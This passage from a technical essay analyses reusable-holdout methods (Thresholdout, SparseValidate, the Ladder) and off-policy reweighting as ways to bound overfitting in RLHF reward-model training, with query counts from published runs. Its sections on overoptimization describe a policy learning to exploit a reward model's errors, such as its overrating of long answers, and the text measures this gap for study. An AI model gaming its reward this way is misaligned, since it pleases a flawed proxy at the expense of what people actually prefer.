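One early RLHF run scored 256,000 responses. With $m$ set to that number, $\tau$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 0.05, $\ln(4m/\beta)$ is about 16.8, and the first expression comes to $1536 \times 16.8 \times 100$, or about 2.6 million holdout points for each unit of $B$. A curator allowed to report ten disagreements therefore needs 26 million. The number of queries has much less effect, since multiplying it by a million would less than double the requirement.

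The second expression is about 469 million times $\sqrt B$. It exceeds the first until $B$ reaches about 33,000, where both require about 85 billion holdout points. Its slower growth is therefore of no practical use at these settings.

Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values to be applied directly, and later work has improved them. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) replaces 1,536 with 768 by using a tighter bound on the Laplace noise, which lets the curator add twice as much noise. This lowers the requirement to 1.3 million points per unit of $B$. The paper also uses the monitor argument of Bassily and colleagues to remove a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$ from the second expression, but with the paper's constants that expression still comes to about 365 million times $\sqrt B$.

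A different analysis requires a smaller holdout set for larger budgets. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, bounded Thresholdout's mean squared error using the information that its answers contain about the holdout set. The required holdout size then grows roughly with $\sqrt B$, without the huge constant. With $T$ = 0.01, their formula requires about 0.94 million points for $B$ = 1 and 11 million for $B$ = 100, where Woodworth and colleagues' version requires 129 million. However, the error bound grows with $1/\sqrt\beta$. At these settings $T$ has to be below 0.022 instead of 0.075, so much smaller disagreements use up the budget.

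Even these bounds are probably loose. Rogers and colleagues searched for the most damaging attack on Thresholdout with 5,000 data points. Under the worst attack they found, Thresholdout's error stayed far below the proven limit, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. They also ran a milder test of up to 40,000 queries, most of them random, with an adaptive query at every perfect square. With more than 5,000 data points, Thresholdout always answered all 40,000 to within 0.1, although the proven bounds gave no useful guarantee at any size they tried. These results don't show how much of the extra data required by the bounds would be needed against a stronger attack.

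*A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) points out that the analyst also has to fix $m$ and $B$ before the first query. It proposes an alternative whose stopping rule depends on how expressive the tested functions have been so far, not on how many there are. With 4,000 holdout points, this method can handle a problem for which Thresholdout's theorem needs a much larger holdout set, even at $B$ = 1.

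When the budget runs out, the curator needs new data, and Woodworth and colleagues suggest charging analysts for it. In one of their schemes, an analyst pays $1/B$ of the cost of the next dataset for each query that causes a disagreement, and a far smaller share for every other query. The old holdout set then becomes public training data. An analyst who never overfits pays very little, even for a long series of queries.

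### The synthetic experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points. Each point had 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their analyst follows a common procedure, first measuring each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets. It keeps the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01, in size, then picks the $k$ of these with the largest training correlations. The classifier sums the chosen attributes, reversing the sign of any with a negative correlation, and predicts the sign of the total.

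With an ordinary holdout set and $k$ = 500, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation, so about 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass the filter by chance. Each has an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. The sum of 500 such attributes favors the correct label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so the expected accuracy is $\Phi(7.6/22.4)$, or 63%. Checking every attribute on the holdout set caused the overfitting.

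The analyst then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, using $T$ = 0.04. An attribute's two correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout nearly always returns the training correlation, and the holdout set has almost no influence on which attributes the analyst picks. The classifier still overfits the *training* set, where the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 70%. But this training accuracy is far from the holdout accuracy, so the final query triggers a correction and the analyst learns that the classifier is no better than chance. Across 100 runs, Dwork and colleagues found essentially no overfitting to the holdout set.

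A curator could prevent false discoveries by never confirming anything, so Dwork and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the analyst could still make real ones. They gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection to the label, shifting each by 0.06 in the label's direction. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst found a good classifier, and the reported accuracy was valid to within the threshold.

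The experiment used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise, and parameters well below those in the proof. For 10,000 statistical queries at a tolerance of 0.1, Theorem 25 requires about 2.1 million holdout points even with $B$ = 1, over 200 times as many as the experiment had. The result therefore shows that the method can work at a realistic size against one ordinary analyst, but not that it would withstand an analyst who sets out to defeat it.

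### Counting the possible answers

SparseValidate, the other algorithm in the same paper, adds no noise. The analyst can submit any yes-or-no test of a dataset, and the curator runs it on the holdout set and reports the result. A "yes" means validation has failed. The curator stops after $m$ tests or $B$ failures, whichever comes first.

The guarantee comes from the same kind of counting that gave the budget for plain accuracy scores. The positions of the failures determine the whole sequence of $m$ results, so with at most $B$ failures there are at most about $m^B$ sequences, and the analyst has at most that many possible next tests. If each of these tests, fixed in advance, would fail on a fresh holdout set with probability at most $p$, then by the union bound the test the analyst submits fails with probability at most $m^B p$.

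SparseValidate tells the analyst that a query has overfitted but doesn't give the right answer. For averages, Dwork and colleagues also find that $B$ can be at most about $\tau^2 n/\ln m$, so the budget grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$. In exchange for these limitations, SparseValidate allows almost any test. For example, an analyst who has fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training set can ask whether the same procedure gives similar parameters on the holdout set, which can't naturally be expressed as a single average.

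The missing corrections are easy to restore. Dwork and colleagues suggest letting the curator report one of $L$ values instead of a plain "yes". With $L$ = 20, it can give the holdout average to the nearest twentieth or so, and the number of possible answer sequences rises only to about $(20m)^B$. If the threshold and the holdout error each take half of a tolerance of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

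$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\beta) + B\ln(20m)}{2\times 0.05^2}.$$

This curator gives the same two kinds of answer as Thresholdout, but it needs about 6,300 holdout points when $m$ = 256,000, $\beta$ = 0.05 and $B$ = 1. The table compares the requirements.

| Curator and analysis | Holdout points, $B$ = 1 | Holdout points, $B$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues | 2.6 million | 259 million |
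| Thresholdout, Woodworth and colleagues | 1.3 million | 129 million |
| Thresholdout, Rogers and colleagues, $T$ = 0.01 | 0.94 million | 11 million |
| Rounded corrections, counting argument | 6,300 | 312,000 |

The millions in the first three rows thus come from the privacy-based proofs, not from reusing a holdout set. The privacy-based bounds scale better with $B$, but at these sizes their constants outweigh that advantage.

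Rogers and colleagues built a practical method, called Guess and Check, on the counting argument. Any algorithm may supply a guess and a margin of error, and the curator checks both against the holdout set. If the guess fails, the curator returns a rounded holdout average and requires stricter evidence from then on, because more answer sequences are now possible. The analyst does not have to fix $B$ in advance. In one run with 30,000 data points and 40,000 queries, only four guesses failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the true error. The guarantee holds against any analyst, but its usefulness depends on good guesses, and an analyst who constantly overfits will soon get margins too wide to be informative.

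Counting works just as well when failures are common and successes are rare. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) consider a scientist who tries many hypotheses and stops after confirming a few. The scientist would quickly exhaust Thresholdout's budget, since most of the hypotheses overfit the exploration data. Their holdout reveals only whether each hypothesis passes, with no score or $p$-value, so the scientist never learns how close a rejected hypothesis came. If each test has a false-positive rate of at most $p$, then the chance of confirming any false hypothesis in $s$ attempts, with at most $k$ confirmations, is at most $s^k p$.

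### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to machine learning competitions, where the organizers mainly need to know how good the best model is. Its algorithm, which uses no noise and no training set, compares each submission's error rate on the hidden data with the last published one. If the new rate is lower by more than a step size $\eta$, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old figure.

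The Ladder also needs no overfitting budget. An error rate lies between 0 and 1 and each new record lowers it by about $\eta$, so the Ladder can publish only about $1/\eta$ records, however many models people submit. A step size of 0.05 allows about twenty. Competitors learn only the dates and values of these records, so Blum and Hardt can prove their theorem with a union bound over all possible histories. For 256,000 submissions, the theorem requires about 108,000 hidden examples to keep the published record within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. With the best choice of $\eta$, the error after $k$ submissions is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of hidden examples. They also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if the competitors fix all their models in advance.

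These figures do not contradict the quadratic limit on adaptive queries, because the Ladder promises less. If $R_t$ is the published figure after $t$ submissions and $R(f_i)$ the true error rate of model $f_i$, the guarantee covers only the leaderboard error,

$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\Big|\min_{1\le i\le t} R(f_i) - R_t\Big|.$$

Under the Ladder, a competitor whose model is worse than the record learns only that it is not clearly better. This blocks the majority-vote attack by hiding which random classifiers scored above 50%. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 random labels, scores reported to five decimal places, as on Kaggle, soon became badly inflated. Under the Ladder, each new record makes another less likely, so only about $\log k$ of $k$ random classifiers set one, and the published score stayed within the range expected from chance.

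That experiment used a version of the Ladder without a fixed step size, which publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models' losses. Blum and Hardt call this rule a heuristic, because the usual significance test assumes models that are independent of the hidden data. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay tests only whether the Ladder does harm.

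A competitor can learn more from the Ladder by using several accounts if each account has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error below $\epsilon$ with $M$ accounts takes on the order of $M/\epsilon^3$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt suggest instead keeping one record for each rank on the leaderboard, regardless of who submitted what.

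The Ladder suits a search for a single best model. But a policy-gradient algorithm learns from the differences between good and bad responses, and a curator that kept repeating the best score so far would hide nearly all of those differences.

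## What counts as the dataset, the query and the curator in reward-model training

The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder apply to a fixed sample, a series of questions about it and a curator who answers them. A training loop consists of comparisons, prompts, a reward model and a changing policy. Before anyone can apply a query budget to it, they have to decide which of these is the dataset, what counts as a query and who acts as the curator. A useful choice meets three conditions:

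- Each query asks for the average of a bounded function over independent samples.
- The curator can compute that average from the stored data.
- The population average is what the developer wants to know.

There are three natural ways to assign the roles, and each fails at least one condition.

| Dataset | Query | Bounded average | Computable from stored data | Quantity of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
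| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Score of one response | No | Yes | No |
| Training prompts | Mean score of one policy | Yes, after rescaling | Yes | No |
| Separate human labels | Win rate of one policy | Yes | No | Yes |

### Each score as a query

One possible mapping treats the comparisons as the dataset, each scored response as a query and the reward model as the curator. The policy submits a response and gets back a score that depends on the comparisons, much as an analyst submits a query and gets an answer that depends on the dataset. Under this mapping, a run that scores 256,000 responses makes 256,000 queries.

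A statistical query $q$ on $n$ comparisons $z_1,\dots,z_n$ has a sample average of the form $\frac1n\sum_i q(z_i)$, in which every comparison contributes its own term. A reward model's score is a fitted network's prediction for a single response. All the comparisons influence it jointly through the network's weights, so it does not split into one term per comparison. Scores also have no fixed range, because the usual output layer makes them unbounded (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*).

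Scores do reduce to averages if each response has its own score and annotators compare the same responses repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare responses A and B, and 750 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10, which depends only on the average of their votes. Rankings of sports teams work like this. Liu and colleagues contrast rankings of a fixed set of items with RLHF, where the policy keeps generating new responses. No annotator has compared a new response with anything, so the reward model extrapolates its score from other texts.

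A developer could instead ask what share of all comparisons a particular response would win, which is a true population average. But almost every response appears in so few comparisons that this share is practically zero. An answer of 0 would be accurate to within 0.1, and the developer would learn nothing about the response from it.

The broader theorem of Bassily and colleagues doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary training does not limit how much one comparison can change a network's scores. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons could still give wrong scores, because the network may be unable to represent people's preferences exactly.

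The developer makes statistical queries to the comparisons only while fitting the reward model. Each gradient step uses an average over comparisons, and the result determines the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. The developer then optimizes the policy against the finished reward model, which is in effect a single released answer, without using the comparisons again.

### Each policy as a query

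The training prompts can also serve as the dataset, with each policy as a query. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent draws from a population and aim to maximize the policy's expected score over that population. To keep the query between 0 and 1, the developer can store a reference answer $y_0$ for each prompt and define

$$q_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big)\big].$$

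This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to the reference answer. Its average over the prompts is the policy's predicted win rate. The developer can estimate this win rate by sampling responses and scoring them, without new human labels. The number of queries is then the number of policies evaluated, which is much smaller than the number of scores.

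The policy's predicted win rate is a valid statistical query, and the theory limits how far its value on the training prompts can differ from its value on new prompts. The two could differ greatly if the policy had memorized a high-scoring answer to every training prompt and wrote nonsense for any other prompt.

Errors in the reward model are a separate problem from overfitting to the training prompts. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers, and the policy learns to write at length. The predicted win rate might be 80% on the training prompts and 79% on new ones, while real annotators prefer the policy's answers only 45% of the time. Adaptive data analysis addresses the one-point gap between training and new prompts. Overoptimization is the 34-point gap between the predicted win rate on new prompts and the annotators' actual preferences. Adding more prompts would only make the estimate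 of the 79% more precise.

Ordinary training has no curator for the prompts, because the optimizer sees every prompt and every score. A developer worried about memorization could hold back some prompts and release the policy's mean score on them through Thresholdout, using its mean score on the training prompts as the candidate answer.

### Human labels as the holdout

A holdout can detect errors in the reward model only if it contains human judgments. The roles then match those in the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues. The reward model and the comparisons used to fit it are on the open training side, and the optimizer can use the reward model without limit. A curator keeps a separate set of human labels and checks the reward model's evaluation of each policy against them.

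The query is the policy's true win rate against the starting policy $\pi_0$, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, call its total preference:

$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The developer wants to know the win rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The samples are independent if the developer picks prompts and annotators at random. Liu and colleagues describe active learning methods that choose each comparison by how much it would add to the earlier ones. These methods need fewer labels to fit a reward model, but the comparisons they choose would not be independent samples.

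The win rate is hard to compute from stored data because each preference label applies to particular responses, and a new policy generates responses that nobody has labeled. An image benchmark avoids this problem because the label belongs to the image and can be used to grade any classifier. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask whether human feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model.

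The developer could collect new labels for every policy, but as with splitting a sample between queries, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of policies. A tolerance of 0.1 requires roughly 100 comparisons per policy.

A second reward model can score any response without new labels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes experiments that use a held-out reference model this way and measure overoptimization as the gap between its scores and those of the optimized reward model. In such experiments, the reference model defines true quality. Outside such experiments, a second reward model is another fallible predictor of what people want and may share errors with the first.

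Stored comparisons can directly answer a narrower query, the reward model's accuracy at predicting them, but high accuracy does not rule out overoptimization.

### Reweighting stored labels

The stored labels can still provide an estimate if the new policy writes similar responses to the old one but in different proportions. For simplicity, suppose each label is a rating $v(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison. The average rating of the new policy's responses is then

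$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[v(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[w(x,y)\,v(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the old policy gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, while the new policy gives each half the time. Annotators approve of 90% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones. Short answers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted approval rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is the new policy's true rate. Without the weights, the estimate from the old labels would be 0.80.

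Every term now comes from stored data, but the weights make the estimate noisier. If no weight exceeds $W$, the mean squared weight under the old policy is at most $W$, because it equals the mean weight under the new policy. The standard error with $n$ labels is then at most $\sqrt{W/n}$, so about $W/\alpha^2$ labels are enough to reduce it to $\alpha$.

For best-of-N sampling, $W$ is at most $N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each response when no two responses have the same score:

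$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x) = F^N - (F^-)^N,$$

where $F$ is the chance that a single draw from the old policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference $F - F^-$ is the old probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$. Factoring the right-hand side gives

$$F^N-(F^-)^N = (F-F^-)\big(F^{N-1}+F^{N-2}F^-+\dots+(F^-)^{N-1}\big) \le N\,\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

since each of the $N$ terms in the second bracket is at most 1. Put simply, best-of-N can return $y$ only if $y$ is among the $N$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its chance in one draw.

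At a tolerance of 0.1, a single query about best-of-100 therefore needs about $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000, labeled responses. A query about best-of-60,000 needs 6 million. Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, implies that the mean squared weight is at most $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, so half as many labels would give the same standard error.

This many labels are needed because few stored responses resemble the ones best-of-N selects. If each individual response is rare and a fraction $u$ of the old policy's responses score below $y$, then $y$ has a weight of about $Nu^{N-1}$. For best-of-100, the weight is about 37 for a response at the 99th percentile and about $10^{-28}$ for a median response. The estimate depends almost entirely on the top few percent of responses, so 10,000 old labels are only as useful as about 200 new ones.

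The ratio can be much smaller than $N$ when there are few possible responses. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-N}$, so its ratio never exceeds 2, however large $N$ is. Most long answers are each very improbable, so their ratios can come close to $N$.

A developer can reduce the weights by collecting labels from a policy closer to the policies it needs to test. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the policy used to gather data strongly affects how accurate the estimates are. In its example, the policy under evaluation chooses among the ten actions with the highest reward probabilities. Data from a policy that chose all actions equally often gave very poor estimates, while data from one that favored high-reward actions gave estimates close to the truth.

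The same idea works for best-of-N. If annotators rate responses that best-of-10 has already selected, the weight for best-of-100 is about $(100u^{99})/(10u^{9})$, which is at most 10. One query then needs about 1,000 labels instead of 10,000. However, these labels are less useful for evaluating the starting policy, because best-of-10 rarely selects that policy's weaker responses.

A policy trained by policy gradients has no comparable limit. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. If the new policy makes every token of a 106-token response 10% more likely, the response's weight, which is the ratio of its new probability to its old one, is $1.1^{106}$, or about 24,000. Xu and colleagues assume in their theorems that this ratio is bounded, and in practice they clip very large ratios.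 Clipping reduces the noise, but it also discounts the responses whose probability increased by the largest factor, where overoptimization is likely to appear.

### Using comparisons instead of ratings

Most stored preference labels are comparisons, which record only that an annotator preferred one response to another, not how good either response was. A developer can use them to estimate the new policy's win rate against the old policy, but not its average rating.

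Suppose the old policy wrote both responses, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and let $Z$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues prove that

$$p(\pi) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,Y_1)\,Z + w(x,Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

Each comparison thus contributes half the weight of the winning response. If the policy hasn't changed, every weight is 1 and the estimate is correctly 50%. Each contribution uses only one ratio because the other response serves as a sample from the old policy, which wrote it. For best-of-N, the mean square of each contribution is at most about $N/4$, so $N/\alpha^2$ comparisons are more than enough.

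These figures are for one policy chosen independently of the holdout, and adaptive queries need more data. With 256,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and one permitted disagreement, the holdout with rounded corrections needed about 6,300 unweighted examples. If the weights can reach 100, the same counting argument, with Bernstein's inequality to account for the variance, requires about 660,000 comparisons. Privacy also requires more noise, because one comparison can now change the answer by $50/n$ instead of $1/n$.

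Computing the weights also requires the old policy's probability for every stored response. These probabilities are easy to get if the developer generated the responses with a known model, but public datasets often mix sources. The responses in PRISM, for example, come from 21 language models. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the missing probabilities by training a model on the stored responses, which adds another source of error.

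Their main proposal, a doubly robust estimator, combines the weights with a preference model. It starts from the win rate that the preference model predicts and adds a correction from the human labels:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\big(w_{i,1}-w_{i,2}\big)\big(Z_i-g_i\big),$$

where $w_{i,1}$ and $w_{i,2}$ are the weights of the two responses and $g_i$ is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first. The estimate approaches the true win rate as $n$ grows if either the preference model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. As in Thresholdout, an open model supplies a candidate answer and the human labels correct it. A good preference model makes the correction smaller on average, but individual annotators' choices still vary, so large weights remain a problem.

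Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier in place of annotators, which let them calculate the new policy's true win rate, 68.1%. With the correct preference model and the correct old probabilities, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The estimator still worked well when they replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers. When they also used the wrong old policy, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

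Reweighting did worse in a test with existing language models. Bhargava and colleagues took 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses, treated Phi-3 as the old policy, and evaluated a series of mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Plain reweighting gave the largest errors of all the methods. For pairs of responses, a fitted preference model did well, but a constant guess of 50% would have too, because the true value was close to 50% for most prompts. The test limited both policies to each prompt's seven stored responses, which avoids the main difficulty with free text, where a new policy can write almost anything.

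### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Stored comparisons can also be used to repair the reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimization to fitting the reward model to one policy's responses and then using it on another's. If the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the starting policy's responses is usually not the best fit for a later policy's. More comparisons from the starting policy would not fix this.

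Their method refits the reward model to the original comparisons by minimizing a weighted Bradley-Terry loss. The weight of each comparison is

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)\,\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)\,\pi_0(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}.$$

The weight is a product of two ratios because the aim is to predict choices between two responses from the *new* policy. For best-of-100, the product can reach 10,000. By the rule used above, estimating one average to within 0.1 could take a million comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the refitted model's excess loss is also proportional to the largest weight.

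In the experiments, a large reward model labeled 278,496 pairs of responses from the starting policy in place of human annotators. Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 sampled responses, refitted the reward model and repeated the process for two or three stages in total. From the second stage on, they penalized the policy's distance from its most recent version instead of from the starting policy.

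They also flattened the weights to reduce noise. Their formula caps each weight at 10 by adding a share of the new policy's probability to the denominator, then raises the result to the power 0.001. The final weights are at most about 1.002, and even an original weight of one in a billion becomes 0.98. All the comparisons therefore count almost equally when the reward model is refitted.

The table shows how often the large reward model scored each policy's responses higher than the dataset's reference responses. Standard training used PPO, except for the largest model, where both methods used GRPO, a related algorithm.

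| Task | Policy | Standard training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

In another experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. No humans judged the responses in either experiment. The extra computation increased total training time for Pythia 1B modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

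Changing the distance penalty accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in a separate comparison on summaries, which used one random seed. PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Resetting the part of PPO that predicts future scores, another feature of the method, raised the win rate only to 60.0%.

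It is unclear how much of the remaining gain is due to the weights, because Ackermann and colleagues did not report refitting the reward model with equal weights. They tried weaker flattening, with powers up to 0.03, but the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend.

The theoretical bound also assumes that the weights do not depend on the comparisons. In practice they do, because the current policy learned from a reward model fitted to those same comparisons. Each refit is another round of adaptive analysis on one dataset, which the bound does not cover. The experiments involved few such rounds. In the longest run, the win rate rose from 74.4% after four stages to 74.9% after five.

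## Reward evaluations in real training runs compared with the query budgets

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Each policy generated 256,000 responses, in 500 batches of 512. PPO split every batch into eight parts and took a gradient step on each, so the policy's weights changed 4,000 times, but the reward model scored new responses in only 500 rounds. The prompts came from a pool of about 31,000, so each was used roughly eight times.

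Ouyang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on contractors' rankings of four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, and they used it in every run. They trained two variants of the policy at three sizes, and the reward model scored about 1.5 million responses in total across these runs. They also used it to choose among supervised models and to pick the best prompt for a GPT-3 baseline. A query budget applies to a dataset, so if scores count as queries, all of these uses count against the budget for the same 33,207 rankings.

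### Which runs reach a million evaluations

An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had already reached a million reward evaluations per run, one for each summary of a Reddit post that the policy generated. The run took about 1,950 batches for the smaller policy and 3,900 for the larger. The reward models were trained on up to 64,000 human comparisons.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted reward models for an Anthropic assistant to 140,000 comparisons and later added 22,000 more. They had 506,000 prompts for training the policy, most of them written by a language model. Scoring one response to each prompt would take about half a million reward evaluations.

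Many recent runs do not use a learned reward model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes two common alternatives: rule-based rewards, and direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports using only rewards that a program could check. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a search agent that produced 640,000 trajectories in 500 steps, with 40,000 gradient updates. Its reward was an exact match with the correct answer. That rule was not fitted to preference data, so a query budget derived from a preference dataset does not apply to the run.

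Current runs with learned reward models vary widely in length. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. In the final stage, the policy wrote five responses to each of 768 prompts per iteration. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29, after scoring about 111,000 responses. Choosing the prompts had taken more evaluations, since the team scored both responses in about 159,000 stored preference pairs, or 318,000 responses. However, it could list all of these in advance, and the theory allows a huge number of such queries.

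Rufus-Air used the openly available reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The prompts came from 75,815 preference pairs in a public dataset, but Chang and colleagues did not use the preference labels for training. The relevant sample size is therefore the size of Skywork's training data, and every other team that optimizes against the same model depends on the same sample.

Ackermann and colleagues trained their standard PPO policy for summaries on 300,000 responses, also well short of a million.

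The longest of these recent runs is in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes three NVIDIA models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The developers fitted a 72-billion-parameter reward model to 82,000 preference pairs. Each policy then generated eight responses to each of 128 prompts per step for about 800 steps, or about 819,000 scored responses. Two of the models used the same reward model for roughly 800 more steps of training on precise instructions, bringing each to about 1.6 million scores. Across all three models, the reward model scored about 4.1 million responses.

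The table compares these counts with the query budget for a curator that adds noise, at a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.1$. It treats each score as a query and each entry in the preference data as an independent sample, though either assumption could be wrong.

| Source | Preference data | Scores in one run | Budget with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 64,000 comparisons | 1 million | 410,000 |
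| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 ranked prompts | 256,000 | 110,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 140,000 comparisons | 506,000, at one per prompt | 2 million |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 pairs | 819,000 to 1.6 million | 670,000 |

### Four ways to count InstructGPT's queries

With $n$ = 33,207 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the formulas given earlier allow the following numbers of adaptive queries, leaving out constants and logarithms:

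- Plain averages: $n\alpha^2 \approx 332$
- Averages plus noise: $n^2\alpha^4 \approx 110{,}000$
- Reweighted sample: $n^2\alpha^2 \approx 11$ million

Whether InstructGPT stayed within these budgets depends on what counts as one query.

| Unit | Queries | Plain averages | Added noise | Reweighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scored response | 256,000 | Over | Over | Within |
| One batch average | 500 | Over | Within | Within |
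| One policy parameter at one update | $6.5\times10^{11}$ | Over | Over | Over |
| The released reward model | 1 | Within | Within | Within |

The third row is for the smallest policy, which has 1.3 billion parameters, with one update counted per batch. Counting all 4,000 gradient steps would multiply the figure by eight.

Some of these comparisons are too close to rely on. The 256,000 scores are only 2.3 times the budget with noise, and the 500 batch averages are 1.5 times the budget for plain averages, so the missing constants could reverse either result. The majority-vote attack would overfit by only about four percentage points after 500 queries to a sample of this size, well within the tolerance of ten. By contrast, the constants in the transfer theorem would require noise averaging 0.019 for even a single query, which exceeds the permitted error of 0.0125.

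The columns for added noise and reweighting are also based on a curator that InstructGPT did not have. They give the query budgets a carefully designed curator could have supported, but the optimizer in the actual run received exact scores and so had no such protection in place.

The 256,000 figure counts the responses that the reward model scored for the optimizer. It treats the comparisons as the dataset and each score as a query, but these scores are not statistical queries, so the theorems don't apply to them.

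**Batch averages.** The figure of 500 makes sense if each policy is a query and the training prompts are the dataset. The sample size is then the 31,144 prompts used to train the policy instead of the 33,207 used for the reward model, which changes the budgets only slightly, to 311 for plain averages and 97,000 for averages with noise. Staying within these budgets would protect against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against errors in the reward model.

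The same count of 500 applies if a curator checks each policy against held-out human labels. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 17,887 more prompts in their validation set. Under the counting argument for rounded corrections, that many independent labels would support 500 checks at a tolerance of 0.1, with up to eight reported disagreements. The original Thresholdout theorem requires 2.6 million labels for 256,000 queries and one disagreement. But the rankings cover old responses, and reweighting them for a new policy would remove much of this advantage.

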